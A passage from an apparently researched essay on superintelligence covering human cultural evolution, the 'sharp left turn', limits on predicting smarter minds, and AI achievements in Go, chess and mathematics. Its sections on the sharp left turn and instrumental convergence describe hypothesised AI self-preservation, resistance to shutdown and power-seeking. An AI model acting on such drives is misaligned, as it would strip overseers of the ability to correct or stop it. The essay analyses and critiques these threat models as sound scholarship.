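| Judging quantities after more is added | 64% | 69% | 61% |
| Using a stick to reach a reward | 23% | 74% | 38% |
| Finding a hidden reward from the noise it makes | 85% | 61% | 56% |
| **All social tasks** | 74% | 36% | 33% |
| Solving a problem after watching a demonstration | 86% | 10% | 7% |
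| Gesturing to show where a reward is | 72% | 74% | 73% |
| Working out what somebody was trying to do | 85% | 59% | 56% |

The children were far better at learning from a demonstration, but they were no better overall at dealing with objects. A child of that age already has a brain more than twice the size of an adult chimpanzee's, so the extra brain tissue had not yet made them better at physical problems in general. Herrmann and colleagues conclude that people evolved special skills for taking part in a culture, which children then use to acquire mathematics, technology and most of the other abilities that distinguish adults from apes.

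The result depends partly on the children's age. The chimpanzees were ten years old on average, while the children would keep improving at physical tasks for many years. Some of that improvement comes from teaching and some from a maturing brain, and the experiment can't separate the two. Herrmann and colleagues also note that the children did better on three tasks that required them to judge a physical cause before acting. The children may therefore have been better at understanding hidden causes in general, including other people's thoughts. If so, the human advantage at this age would be a more general improvement in thinking, which would better support the argument from evolution.

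### Culture as the cause

The anthropologist Joseph Henrich argues in his 2015 book *The Secret of Our Success* that people owe their dominance mainly to what they learn from one another. One of his examples is the explorers Robert Burke and William Wills, who ran out of supplies in the Australian interior in 1861. The local Yandruwandha people made cakes from a fern called nardoo, which they prepared in a way that made it safe to eat. Burke and Wills ate large amounts of nardoo without preparing it properly, grew steadily weaker and died. Their companion John King survived because the Yandruwandha took him in. The explorers were as intelligent as anyone, but they could not work out in a few months what the Yandruwandha had learned over many generations.

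Hanson similarly holds that people pulled ahead of other animals once they could share innovations and build on them. The dates support this view. Our species has existed for about 300,000 years, with brains much like today's, but built its first cities only about 6,000 years ago.

A simple model shows how a small change in the ability to learn from others could have such a large effect. Let each generation retain a share $r$ of what the previous one knew and add an amount $a$ of its own:

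$$K_{t+1} = rK_t + a.$$

If $r$ is below 1, knowledge levels off at $a/(1-r)$. A species that retains half of its knowledge never accumulates more than two generations' worth of discoveries. One that retains 90% levels off at ten generations' worth, and one that retains 99% at a hundred. If nothing is lost, knowledge keeps growing without limit. The brain changes that raised $r$ from 0.9 to 0.99 might have been slight and might not have made any individual noticeably better at solving problems alone.

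Culture could not have done this without a suitable brain. In the late 1940s the psychologists Keith and Catherine Hayes raised a chimpanzee called Viki in their home like a child. After years of training, she could say about four words. Speech was a harsh test because chimpanzee vocal tracts are badly suited to it, but apes that learned signs or symbols did not build a body of knowledge either. Yudkowsky argues that even if chimpanzees could transfer skills directly from brain to brain, they would probably never understand linear algebra.

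Brains and culture were each nearly worthless without the other, so nobody can say how much of the gulf is due to either, just as nobody can say how much of a rectangle's area is due to its width. Even so, culture's role weakens the argument from evolution, because the gulf is between a civilisation and a troop of chimpanzees, while the modest difference in size is between individual brains.

### What natural selection favoured

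Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, gave a different reply in his 2018 essay *Takeoff Speeds*. He argued that chimpanzees are almost useless at technology because natural selection never favoured being good at it. Being slightly better at something that would only become useful a million years later did not help an ape leave more surviving offspring. Humans and chimpanzees differ much less in the abilities that selection did favour in chimpanzees. When general intelligence began to help our ancestors survive, it improved continuously, and technology appeared as a by-product. AI developers, by contrast, aim for useful systems from the start. Christiano therefore expected AI to become more useful steadily, with no equivalent of the long period in which apes had large brains but no technology. Alexander's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* describes him as Hanson's successor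 in defending gradual progress.

The record since 2018 fits his account fairly well. AI systems have been useful for years even though they still fail at many everyday office jobs, whereas a chimpanzee would not be useful in an office.

In *Continuing the takeoffs debate*, Richard Ngo divides Christiano's reply into two claims, that human progress would have been much less abrupt if natural selection had favoured cultural ability all along, and that AI developers will continually work on whatever makes their systems more capable. To assess the claim about evolution, Ngo asked *Are there simple changes to chimps (or other animals) that would make them much better at accumulating culture?* One reader answered that such changes obviously exist, since humans evolved, unless evolution got extraordinarily lucky with many mutations at once. The reader thought the more important question was whether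 AI developers would overlook such simple changes too.

Christiano is probably right that developers, who look for improvements on purpose, are less likely than natural selection to overlook one for long. But they can only pursue what they can measure or imagine, so his argument doesn't rule out such an oversight. The basic idea of letting models reason before answering is simple, yet developers found its value only around 2024, years after the first large language models. It produced a large improvement, though one much smaller than the gap between apes and people.

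### The sharp left turn

In *A central AI alignment problem* (2022), Nate Soares, then head of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, used the step from ape to human to predict how AI would develop. He expected some team to build a system that could suddenly apply its abilities far beyond its training, a change he called the sharp left turn. The system would master physics, bioengineering and psychology without specific training for its most impressive feats, just as people reached the Moon without generations of selection for rocket engineering. The change would not require a machine to redesign itself, since people outstripped other animals without being able to redesign their brains.

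The prediction also concerns alignment, meaning whether an AI pursues the goals its developers intended. Alignment Forum's *Sharp Left Turn* defines a sharp left turn as a scenario in which an AI's abilities carry over to many new domains but its alignment does not. Soares draws an analogy with contraception. Natural selection gave apes hunger and sexual desire because these led them to leave more descendants. When those descendants became able to reason about reproduction, they did not adopt it as their goal. They kept the desires and invented condoms. He thinks methods that made an AI accept being shut down during training could fail in the same way once it became much more capable.

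One of his readers asked whether raising a child is also a real example of developing intelligence, which would mean that evolution is not the only one. Children become far more capable over twenty years without a single sharp break, and they often keep some of their parents' values. But children inherit brains that evolved to learn from parents, and an AI does not.

Quintin Pope made a more specific objection in *Does human evolution imply a sharp left turn from AIs?*. Evolution, he argued, changes the genes only slightly in each generation, while each brain starts learning from scratch and takes billions of learning steps in its lifetime. For most of evolutionary history, nearly everything a brain had learned was lost when it died. Once culture let individuals build on what their predecessors had learned, progress was bound to speed up enormously. AI training, by contrast, adjusts the network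 itself at every step, so the system keeps what it learns, and language models start by absorbing a large part of what people have written. On this account, human progress jumped because culture removed an obstacle that AI training never had.

This is the best objection to the analogy, and it explains why progress could be abrupt for humans but not for AI. It fits a model's training better than its use, though. A copy of a model may work on a problem for hours and find a good approach, but most of what it worked out is lost when the session ends, apart from any notes or code it saved. Something like the old obstacle may therefore remain, and removing it could speed up progress again.

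Steven Byrnes later reviewed the dispute in *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse*. He also considers the opposite claim, that alignment carries over to new situations better than ability does. He traces part of the disagreement to different assumptions about how closely people will supervise AI systems, since developers have fewer chances to correct a system that learns more on its own. He finds reasons for both reassurance and concern but ends up mostly pessimistic.

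Soares wrote that he might change his mind if AI passed certain levels of ability without a sharp left turn, but he could not say in advance which levels. He also thought most of the warning he expected had already arrived. His prediction is therefore hard to test before it comes true. AI has become much more capable since 2022, but unevenly. This counts somewhat against a single leap across every field, though it doesn't exclude one later.

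### How much one case can support

The step from ape to human proves that minds can differ greatly in what they achieve without a hundredfold larger brain or entirely new parts, but not that any modest improvement will have such an effect. If tripling the size of a mind were enough, AI would already have made several such jumps. Effective compute grows 10.7-fold a year by Epoch AI's figure, so it triples about every five or six months. Models have improved a great deal over those triplings, but most steps have looked more like the one from baboon to gorilla.

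It is also hard to draw conclusions from the fact that intelligence evolved, because nobody exists to notice on planets where it didn't. The human case could therefore be a freak accident. Yudkowsky, following work by Bostrom, Hanson and Carl Shulman, thinks such an accident is unlikely to have happened in the last few million years. He compares evolution to a crowd of lockpickers who have five hours to open five locks, each of which takes ten or a hundred hours on average. Almost all of them fail, and the few who succeed will typically have spent similar lengths of time on each lock, however hard it was. By the same reasoning, extremely improbable steps in evolution should be spread fairly evenly over the history of life, and the period from *Australopithecus* to modern humans is probably too short to include one.

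That makes the step look repeatable in principle, but it happened in only one lineage, which is too few to tell how often such steps occur. Yudkowsky takes its uniqueness as evidence that intelligence did not become steadily harder to improve. If it had, he argues, other species should have been catching up, just as many species have evolved effective poisons. But the first species to accumulate culture would gain so much from it that others would have little time to catch up, even if each later improvement in the brain were harder than the last.

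### Whether there could be another threshold

Even if language was a threshold and crossing it brought most of the benefit, large gains could still come from discovery. In the model of accumulating knowledge, raising $r$ from 0.9 to 0.99 multiplies the ceiling by ten, but once people lose almost nothing, better copying adds little. Growth then depends on $a$, the amount each generation discovers.

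Yudkowsky doubts that people have fully crossed the threshold. He argues that a species that began to talk so recently could easily be 1% of the way over it rather than 99%. People still pass on skills slowly and incompletely, while digital minds might copy them outright. He admits that the first 1% could be worth more than the other 99%. But he also notes that the printing press was followed by larger gains than speech or writing had brought, which is hard to reconcile with a single threshold in the distant past. The comparison is suggestive but not conclusive, because many other things changed in Europe after printing.

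He also suggests a different kind of threshold. A mind that could rewrite its own code might give itself a new way of representing each problem it met, which people do only slowly, by inventing notations and practising with them. Such a mind would raise $a$, and nothing about language suggests that $a$ has reached a limit.

A high score on a test would be poor evidence of a new threshold, because ordinary improvement also produces high scores. The effects of crossing a threshold might also be slow to appear. An observer of the first people with fully developed language would have seen small bands of hunters with stone tools, and might have noticed little that set them apart from their neighbours.

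Testing whether AI systems can accumulate knowledge without people would be more informative. Researchers could give a system a hard, open-ended problem for a week, let it pass on what it learned to a fresh copy for another week, and so on. If results levelled off after a few copies, the system would resemble a species with a low $r$. If results kept improving over hundreds of copies, while an older model's levelled off however many copies it used, the newer model would have crossed a threshold that the older one could not cross with more time or more copies. Researchers would have to rule out help from human corrections and from answers already in the training data. They would also need to repeat the test on several kinds of problem, because a system might accumulate knowledge in mathematics, where it can check its own work, but not in biology, where it has to wait for experiments.

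## Can a lesser mind predict a greater one?

A machine that had crossed such a threshold could make plans that no person would have thought of. According to the event horizon thesis, this means that nobody can predict the future past the point where smarter-than-human minds exist. The argument runs:

1. To predict what a smarter agent will choose, a forecaster must be at least as smart as the agent.
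2. Once smarter-than-human minds exist, the future will depend on their choices.
3. So people cannot predict the future past that point.

Step 1 is close to true for particular choices. But the conclusion follows only if a forecaster who can't predict the choices can't predict their results either, and in many familiar cases people can predict the results without predicting the choices.

### What Vinge claimed

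The thesis began as a difficulty in writing fiction. Vinge's 1966 story "Bookworm, Run!" was about a chimpanzee with human intelligence, and the important sequel would have been about the first human with amplified intelligence. The LessWrong article *Vingean uncertainty* quotes Vinge's recollection that he tried something similar and that the editor John Campbell rejected it, saying, "Sorry—you can't write this story. Neither can anyone else." An author can easily say that a character is brilliant, but has to think of any brilliant plan the character makes.

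Vinge put the claim more strongly on some occasions than on others. In a 1995 interview with *Wired*, archived in Elon University's database of predictions, he said that things would be "completely unknowable" beyond that point. In 1998 he claimed only that superhuman intelligence would bring forms of progress "qualitatively less understandable than advances of the past". He still leaned towards the strong version that year, but said he found a more level-headed view increasingly plausible. His *Talk for Accelerating Change 2005* described what comes afterwards as "less knowable/predictable than before".

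Vinge took the word "singularity" from mathematics and physics, where it marks a place at which a simple, smooth model fails and a more complicated description has to replace it. He never claimed that anything would become infinite. He also made predictions about the world after the singularity. In his 1993 essay, for instance, he expected that superhuman minds would still have uses for machines of roughly human ability, some of which might only process signals.

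The phrase "absolutely unpredictable", from Yudkowsky's 2007 post on the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's blog, fairly describes the *Wired* interview but not most of what Vinge wrote later.

### Moves and results

The usual argument for step 1 comes from chess. Anyone who could predict every move Deep Blue would make could play as well as Deep Blue by making those moves. Its programmers were much weaker players, so they must have given up the ability to predict its moves. Arbital's *Vinge's Principle* adds that this applies only to people without a machine's help, since anyone could predict the moves by running a second copy of the program.

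The programmers could still predict that Deep Blue would usually win. The Elo rating system, which the World Chess Federation adopted in 1970, shows how precise such a prediction can be. It gives each player a number based on past results. A win counts as 1 point, a draw as half a point and a loss as 0. If one player's rating is $d$ points higher than the opponent's, that player's expected score per game is

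$$E = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{-d/400}}.$$

With a gap of 400 points, $10^{-d/400}$ is 0.1, so the expected score is 1/1.1, or about 0.91. With a gap of 1,000 points, the expected score is about 0.997.

| Rating gap | Stronger player's expected score | Points the stronger player drops in 1,000 games |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 500 |
| 200 | 0.76 | 240 |
| 400 | 0.91 | 91 |
| 600 | 0.97 | 31 |
| 800 | 0.990 | 10 |
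| 1,000 | 0.997 | 3 |

The formula doesn't include openings or plans. A beginner who knows only the two ratings can be almost certain of the result at the bottom of the table and still have no idea what the stronger player will do next.

The formula works fairly well in practice. Berg tested it in *Statistical Analysis of the Elo Rating System in Chess* on about 2.1 million games between strong human players and nearly 100,000 between chess engines (programs) with superhuman ratings. The formula leaves out the advantage of moving first, which is worth about 35 rating points to human players. It also predicts slightly too high a score for human favourites and too low a score for engine favourites. Berg estimates that a player rated 2,400, playing white against Magnus Carlsen when Carlsen was rated 2,872, would score about 0.15 per game, while the formula predicts 0.06. That difference matters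 to a tournament player, but Carlsen is the clear favourite either way. The figure for a 1,000-point gap is less certain, because players so far apart seldom meet.

An expected score also counts each draw as half a win, so it is not quite a probability of winning. A score of 0.91 could come from 91 wins and 9 losses in 100 games, or from 82 wins and 18 draws. The formula gives two equally rated machines 0.5 each, however good they are. Someone could therefore use it to predict that several equally rated superintelligences would outplay people, but not which of them would outplay the others.

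Step 1 also suggests that a smarter mind should be good at predicting a less capable one, but this isn't generally true of chess moves. In *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior*, McIlroy-Young, Sen and colleagues (2020) measured how often chess engines chose the move a human player had made. A strong engine matched the human's move about 40% of the time, and no engine did so more than 46% of the time. Weakening an engine by limiting how far it searched ahead did not help. Even for fairly weak players, the strongest version of the engine Stockfish predicted moves better than the weaker versions, although it played far better than those players did.

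Programs that learned from records of human games did better. *Otter* (2026) describes one that also uses the earlier moves of the game and predicts 55% of human moves, two percentage points more than the previous best. A program like this relies more on knowledge of how people play than on skill at chess. People might similarly train programs to predict a superhuman machine from records of its behaviour, as long as the machine kept behaving as it had before.

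A forecaster who has a 55% chance of guessing each move correctly would have about a 1 in 400 chance of getting ten in a row right, if the guesses were independent. Yet the result of the same game could be 99.7% certain.

### Vingean uncertainty

Yudkowsky uses the term Vingean uncertainty for the state in which a person cannot predict a smarter agent's particular actions but can still predict something about their results. As the agent becomes more capable, the person becomes less sure of the actions and more sure of the result.

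*Vingean uncertainty* describes a hypothetical onlooker who assigns a probability to each of Deep Blue's legal moves on every turn. If there are 20 moves and she can't tell which are more likely, she gives each one 5%. A second machine, RandomBlue, draws its moves at random using her probabilities. On any given turn, she assigns the same probabilities to both machines' moves, but she expects Deep Blue to win the game and RandomBlue to lose it.

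She should react differently to surprising moves from Deep Blue and RandomBlue. If Deep Blue makes a move that looked bad to her, it has probably found something she missed, so her opinion of its position should rise. The same move from RandomBlue is probably just bad. She knows that Deep Blue chooses its moves to win, but her list of probabilities for each turn leaves that out. A perfect reasoner could never be in her situation, because it would work out where every sequence of moves led.

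In *Belief in Intelligence*, Yudkowsky gives the example of a friend driving him to the airport through a city he doesn't know. He can't predict a single turn, yet he is confident enough of arriving that he gets into the car. His confidence depends on knowing that his friend wants him to catch the flight, plans well enough to get him there, and knows the streets, but not on knowing where in the city they started.

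Knowing the agent's goal is the hardest of these conditions to meet with a machine. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a chess engine's makers accidentally built it to lose. Its expected score then cannot rise above 0.9, because if it was built to lose, greater strength makes it lose more reliably. A 1,000-point rating advantage gives 0.897, and further improvement adds almost nothing. Beyond a certain level of skill, nearly all the remaining uncertainty about the result comes from uncertainty about the engine's goal.

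Chess is also unusually constrained, with three possible results that both players know before the game starts. In *Cognitive uncontainability*, Yudkowsky (2015) describes a novice playing a chess program. The novice cannot imagine everything the program might do on the board, but knows that it will not reach out and upset the board. A superintelligence in the wider world would have no such list of legal moves. If its goal were to cure a disease and it was competent enough, a forecaster could predict that the disease would disappear but not what else would change. Similarly, the passenger in the car knows that he will reach the airport but not whether his friend will run a red light.

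In very simple domains, even the moves of a superintelligence become predictable. Two players who know the best play in noughts and crosses will always draw, and no amount of intelligence can improve on that play.

### The exchange of 1998

The most thorough early debate about prediction is in the collection of comments on Vinge that Hanson edited in 1998. Hanson invited 34 people to comment, 13 did, and Vinge replied to each. A two-week mailing-list discussion followed.

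Nick Bostrom, then a doctoral student, pointed out that people used the word "singularity" for three claims, which he called verticality, the claim that technological progress will become extremely fast; superintelligence, the claim that people will create superhuman AI; and unpredictability, the claim that beyond some point nobody can predict anything, except perhaps what follows directly from physics. Vinge seemed to believe all three. Bostrom thought the first two might well be true and the third false, and he regretted that some people had made unpredictability part of the definition. He argued that if nobody could know anything about what would follow, nobody would have a reason to try to make it go well, which is a reason to hope the claim is false but not evidence that it is.

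Bostrom did offer evidence of another kind, the values of the people who would build the first superintelligences or become them. These people could influence what the superintelligences valued, and a superintelligence with advanced technology could then make the world fit its values. Predicting the distant future would therefore require knowing only which values the most influential people would hold when they built superintelligence. Each plausible set of values defines an end state that contains as much as possible of what those values favour, and the world would settle into one of these states. Bostrom called this the track hypothesis. He added that a superintelligence could want only to turn the matter of the universe into as many park benches as possible, though it was hard to see why anybody would build such a superintelligence.

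This is Vingean uncertainty applied to history, and it fails if forecasters don't know the machine's goal. In 1998 Bostrom thought that a superintelligence would share its creators' values unless they made a serious mistake. In his 2014 book he described giving a machine the right values as extremely hard, so he no longer thought such a mistake unlikely. The hypothesis also assumes that one set of values wins outright. If several superintelligences with different goals had to bargain, the result might resemble none of the end states. Bostrom also admitted that a forecaster who knew the winning values might still be unable to work out which arrangement of matter would best satisfy them.

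Hanson replied to the "opaque wall" that he saw no sharp horizon, only vision that "fades into a fog of possibilities, as usual". He thought people could reason abstractly about minds more capable than their own, and noted that Vinge himself liked to imagine what things would be like afterwards.

An argument the philosopher Karl Popper made in the 1950s supports Hanson. Popper argued that nobody can predict in detail what science will discover, because anyone who could would already have made the discovery. Step 1 of the event horizon argument is the same point applied to smarter minds. But Popper's version applies to ordinary human progress, and people have made useful forecasts throughout it. Nobody in 1900 could have described the transistor, but an engineer could have predicted that calculating would become cheaper. Superhuman researchers would make the future harder to foresee and shorten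 how far ahead we could forecast, which is roughly what Vinge claims in his milder wording.

In the best-known complaint, Anders Sandberg wrote that many discussions of the subject end with the statement that nobody can predict anything about the world after the singularity, which stops further inquiry just as "It is the Will of God" does. Hanson and the writer Damien Broderick both quoted the remark in their comments. According to Broderick, Sandberg was criticising the idea of a transcendent change in humanity, which he distinguished from a limit on prediction. Hanson used the remark against Vinge's word "unknowable" and asked Vinge to rebuke the fans who told others to stop analysing what would follow the singularity.

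Vinge did not quite do so, but he agreed that people should speculate. He said that if the transition were slow enough for people to respond, speculating would be "a matter of life and death". In *Singularity*, a message to the mailing list on September 7, Hanson (1998) said he was mostly satisfied that Vinge did not literally mean "unknowable". Nine days later he had lost patience, and concluded that by "singularity" Vinge seemed to mean only that big changes will come when there are superhuman minds.

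In a 1998 message, Vinge accepted that someone becoming more than human would experience the change as a receding horizon. He still preferred the term "singularity", partly because "horizon" suggests that the same person arrives on the other side. He doubted this, just as he doubted that a child is simply an enhanced embryo.

Michael Nielsen argued that a future is predictable to some degree whenever a forecaster has good reason not to give every possibility the same probability. In 1996, for example, nobody could be certain that Bill Clinton would beat Bob Dole, but sensible people thought he was more likely to win. By that standard, the strong thesis of total unpredictability is almost certainly false, because a single justified forecast would refute it.

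Hal Finney, a programmer who joined the mailing-list discussion, applied a similar standard to insects, which others had used to illustrate how little a lesser mind can know of a greater one. A butterfly understands nothing about people, but it avoids large animals, which helps it because some people do try to catch butterflies. Finney concluded that people might correctly predict the few features of superhuman behaviour that they could represent. His example also shows the limit of such predictions, since avoiding large animals does not protect butterflies from insecticides or the loss of meadows, which have killed far more of them than nets have.

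### Predictions from physics

Bostrom, Nielsen and others proposed forecasts that would hold whatever superhuman minds thought. The most secure come from physical law. If nothing can travel faster than light, a message between Earth and Mars takes at least three minutes. A mind that ran a million times faster than a human one would experience those three minutes as nearly six years. So a very fast mind would have to be compact or have parts that worked largely independently.

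Physics also limits how well any mind could predict the world. AI Impacts, a research group, gives the example of a pinball bouncing between round disks. Any error in the ball's measured position grows about fivefold with each bounce. After 12 bounces, an error the width of an atom has grown by a factor of $5^{12}$, or about 240 million, to about two centimetres, which is as large as a disk. Nobody can measure the ball's position more finely than the width of an atom, so no intelligence can predict its path for more than about 12 bounces.

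*How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?* mentions Anderson and Lawrence's argument that the complexity of the environment limits prediction and therefore limits intelligence. The conclusion doesn't necessarily follow, because an agent can often control what it can't predict. A pinball player can keep the ball in play without calculating its twentieth bounce, by waiting for it to come down and hitting it with a flipper. A superintelligence could control many chaotic systems in the same way if it could watch them closely and act often enough.

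These forecasts assume that physicists have the relevant laws right. That is fairly safe, because revisions to physics have usually left well-tested limits in place under ordinary conditions. But the forecasts mostly rule things out. Nielsen conceded that such limits are arguably not very interesting, and he wasn't sure how much anyone could say about social, political and economic institutions.

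Bostrom expected a superintelligence to spread through space in a growing sphere, at a substantial fraction of the speed of light. Physics limits how fast the sphere can grow, but the prediction also assumes that the machine would want what lies outside it.

### Predictions from competition

Economists forecast prices without knowing what buyers and sellers are thinking. Bostrom suggested that if many independent superintelligences competed, economic rationality would make some of their behaviour predictable too.

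Hanson took this approach much further in his 2016 book *The Age of Em*, about a world in which companies can copy simulated human brains. Suppose running one more copy of a worker costs a dollar an hour. If the worker earned five dollars an hour, anyone with spare computers could make a profit by running more copies, and would continue until competition pushed the wage down to about a dollar. The reasoning does not depend on how clever the workers are or what work they do.

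The economic forecast holds only if many owners compete without colluding and no law or other constraint limits the number of copies. If one superintelligence controlled everything, it could set whatever wages it liked. Bostrom himself suspected that there might not be several independent competitors. Yudkowsky raised a deeper doubt in his 1998 comments, asking whether an observer could even distinguish separate agents. Minds that could merge, split and share memories might not stay separate long enough to compete. Economic forecasts therefore seem most useful for a period in which superhuman systems belong to many rival owners, and much less useful for whatever might follow.

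### Shared subgoals

The most influential attempt to forecast superhuman behaviour tries to do so without knowing the machine's goal. In *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), the computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued that AI systems with very different goals would tend to seek some of the same things, unless their designers took steps to prevent it. Bostrom developed the idea, which he called instrumental convergence, in a 2012 paper and in his 2014 book. His list includes preserving oneself, keeping one's present goals, becoming more intelligent, and acquiring better technology and more resources. For example, a machine whose goal is to prove theorems and one whose goal is to design park benches can both use more computers, and neither can finish its work if somebody switches it off.

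If this is right, a forecaster can recognise purposeful behaviour without knowing its purpose. *Vingean uncertainty* gives the example of people finding a giant alien machine. If the machine gathered energy and carried it through superconducting cables, they could infer that somebody had designed it well, even if they never learned what the energy was for.

A simple calculation shows why such a tendency might exist. Suppose an agent can either let people switch it off, which leads to one outcome, or stay on and choose among nine others. If its goal is random, each of the ten outcomes is equally likely to be its favourite, so there is a 90% chance that it prefers to stay on. Alexander Turner and colleagues proved results of this kind in *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2021) for idealised agents that always act optimally.

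Critics have attacked both the assumption that goals are random and the counting of outcomes. Developers train systems to do particular things, and training might favour the one goal in ten that would lead a system to allow itself to be switched off. The count also depends on how finely one divides the outcomes. Turner himself later cautioned that a theorem about optimal agents is weak evidence about the systems that training produces.

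In *Instrumental Divergence* (2024), the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow used decision theory to argue that agents with random desires would lean towards choices that leave less to chance, preserve their present desires and give them more choices later. He found no general bias towards the other items on Bostrom's list, such as acquiring resources, and concluded that the biases he did find gave Bostrom's fears weak support at best.

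Christian Tarsney, another philosopher, examined the claim as a forecast in *Will Artificial Agents Pursue Power by Default?* (2025). He found some truth in it but doubted that it would predict much, because we often can't tell which of two options gives an agent more power without knowing what the agent wants. For example, a fishing fleet and a television station give their owners power over different things. He thought the claim would predict more about an agent with a good chance of gaining absolute or nearly absolute power, since such power would help with almost any goal.

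Tarsney's distinction seems right, and it means that the forecast is weakest for the systems people could most easily test it on. An AI only somewhat more capable than people would take a large risk by trying to seize resources, and might do better by co-operating. A machine with the goal of finishing one report by Friday would gain little from a second data centre. Nielsen made a similar point in 1998, observing that the physicist Richard Feynman never ran for president. Very intelligent agents may not want to dominate every part of other people's lives, or be able to.

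Subgoals are also a poor guide to individual actions. A beginner who predicts that a chess engine will try to keep its queen will usually be right, because a queen is useful in almost any plan. But an engine sometimes gives up its queen to force checkmate, so the prediction fails when the engine's superior skill matters most.

### What people can forecast

The grounds for prediction differ greatly in strength, and each depends on assumptions that a forecaster can state in advance.

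| Feature of a world with superintelligence | Grounds | What the forecast assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing outruns light, and some chaotic systems stay unpredictable | Physical law | Present physics is right about these limits |
| Superhuman machines win contests against people | Superior skill | They want to win, and the contest leaves room for skill |
| The world comes to fit a machine's goal | Skill combined with a known goal | Forecasters know the goal, and no equal rival stands in the way |
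| The wages of copied workers fall to the cost of running them | Competition | Many separate owners compete, and nothing else limits copying |
| Machines resist shutdown and gather resources | Shared subgoals | They have lasting goals that these things serve, and a good chance of success |
| Particular inventions, plans and strategies | None | People cannot forecast these in detail |

The strong event horizon thesis is right only about the last row. Forecasts in the other rows can be useful, but all except the one from physics require knowing the machines' goals or how many independent machines there are. Those facts depend partly on engineering and politics, which people can investigate and influence before any superintelligence exists. But a forecaster who knows a machine's goal only from what its developers intended can be no more confident in the forecast than in the developers' success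 at giving the machine that goal.

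## What machines beyond human ability look like to humans

No machine is superintelligent, but in Go, chess and parts of mathematics, machines have already produced work that no person had managed. These cases show how far people can foresee, check and understand such work, and checking has usually been the easiest.

### Move 37

In March 2016 DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo played five games in Seoul against Lee Sedol, one of the best players in the world. On move 37 of the second game it placed a stone on the fifth line from the edge, diagonally above one of Lee's. Teachers had long taught that a stone so far from the edge, so early in the game, gives up too much territory beneath it. One English-language commentator thought the move was a mistake, and Lee spent more than ten minutes on his reply. AlphaGo won the game, and the match 4–1.

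DeepMind trained part of AlphaGo to predict human players' moves, and that part put the chance of a human playing move 37 at about 1 in 10,000. AlphaGo played the move anyway because its search of later positions favoured it. Hardly anyone would have predicted the move, even though a forecaster who knew the program's strength could have predicted that it would win.

Winning the game was weak evidence that the move was good, since AlphaGo might have won without it. But commentators could soon explain that the move gave up territory at the edge for influence over the centre, which helped AlphaGo in later fighting. Professionals later learned a great deal from such programs. In *Superhuman artificial intelligence can improve human decision-making by increasing novelty*, Shin, Kim and colleagues (2023) used a strong Go program to rate more than 5.8 million moves that professionals had made since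 1950. The quality of play had changed little for decades, then rose after AlphaGo's victories as players tried more moves nobody had played before. Memorised openings may explain part of the rise.

### Teaching AlphaZero's concepts to grandmasters

Go players learned what they could by watching. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) tried to find chess concepts inside AlphaZero's network and teach them to people. AlphaZero, also from DeepMind, had learned chess only by playing against itself, so it could have ideas that don't appear in any human game.

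The method had four steps:

1. The researchers recorded the network's internal activity, a long list of numbers, for positions that followed from AlphaZero's chosen move and for positions that followed from weaker moves it had rejected.
2. They looked for a weighting $v$ of those numbers that gave the chosen line a higher score than the rejected one, so that $v \cdot z^{+} > v \cdot z^{-}$, where $z^{+}$ and $z^{-}$ are the activity in the two lines. Each such weighting was a candidate concept.
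3. They kept the candidates that patterns from AlphaZero's own games expressed better than patterns from human games did.
4. They trained an earlier, weaker version of AlphaZero on example positions for each concept, and kept the concept only if the weaker version then did better on new examples.

Four grandmasters then each tried some puzzles unaided, studied AlphaZero's solutions to others that used the same concepts, and tried new ones. Nobody explained the concepts in words. All four found AlphaZero's move more often in the last round than in the first.

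The gains are encouraging, but four players solving a few dozen puzzles each is too small a sample to show how large the effect is, and some of the improvement may have come from practice. The researchers also discarded any concept the weaker program couldn't learn, so their results show that people can learn some of a superhuman player's ideas, but not how many.

### Results that mathematicians could absorb

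In mathematics, a surprising result can come with a proof that anyone may examine. In 1946 Paul Erdős asked how many pairs of points can be exactly one unit apart among $n$ points on a plane. He showed that a suitably scaled square grid gives $n^{1 + c/\log\log n}$ such pairs, for some constant $c$, which is only slightly more than $n$. He conjectured that no arrangement does substantially better, meaning that the exponent must approach 1 as $n$ grows. According to OpenAI, mathematicians generally believed that grids were essentially the best possible.

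In May 2026 one of the company's internal models disproved the conjecture. *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture* (Alon, Bloom and colleagues, 2026) gives a simplified version of the model's proof. Grids have many pairs of points at the same distance because some whole numbers are the sum of two squares in several ways. For example, 65 is both 1 + 64 and 16 + 49, so a point in a large grid has 16 others at a distance of $\sqrt{65}$. The model replaced the grid with points from richer number systems, and used more complicated systems as the number of points grew. This gives at least $n^{1+\varepsilon}$ pairs for some fixed $\varepsilon$ above zero. In the paper's simplest example $\varepsilon$ is about $6 \times 10^{-38}$, so the guaranteed number of pairs doesn't reach twice the number of points until $n$ has about $5 \times 10^{36}$ digits.

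In April, Thomas Bloom, who runs a website on Erdős's problems, had put this one on a list of the ten best. He expected AI to make progress on a couple of them eventually, but not within a month. He later thought people had missed the construction because finding it required an unlikely combination. A mathematician had to spend serious time on the problem, try to disprove what Erdős believed, persist with number systems that looked unpromising, and know a specialised part of number theory well enough to see that the necessary tools already existed. The model could draw on broad knowledge and keep working on approaches that looked unpromising.

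Timothy Gowers, a Fields Medalist, first heard the news on a video call and mistakenly thought the model had proved the conjecture. He spent the evening considering that it might soon be all over for mathematicians. The next morning he was relieved to learn that it had found a counterexample, because he could imagine a machine doing that by trying many things and getting lucky, though he didn't say this had happened. If a person had submitted the paper to the *Annals of Mathematics*, the field's leading journal, he would have recommended acceptance "without any hesitation", and he thought no earlier AI proof had come close to that standard.

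People understood this proof well enough to improve it. Will Sawin, another of the mathematicians, saw that one prime number would do where the model had used many. Bloom was more reserved about what the proof taught them, thinking it showed that number theory has more to contribute to such problems than anyone suspected, but brought no new geometric tools, which a proof of the conjecture would probably have needed.

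The next advance concerned the Riemann zeta function, a formula that turns one complex number into another. The inputs that make it zero, called its zeros, determine how the prime numbers are distributed. According to the Riemann hypothesis, all of these zeros, apart from a well-understood family, lie on a vertical line called the critical line. Mathematicians had proved that at least 41.6% of them do. In August Anthropic announced that an unreleased version of Claude had raised the proven share to 67.2%.

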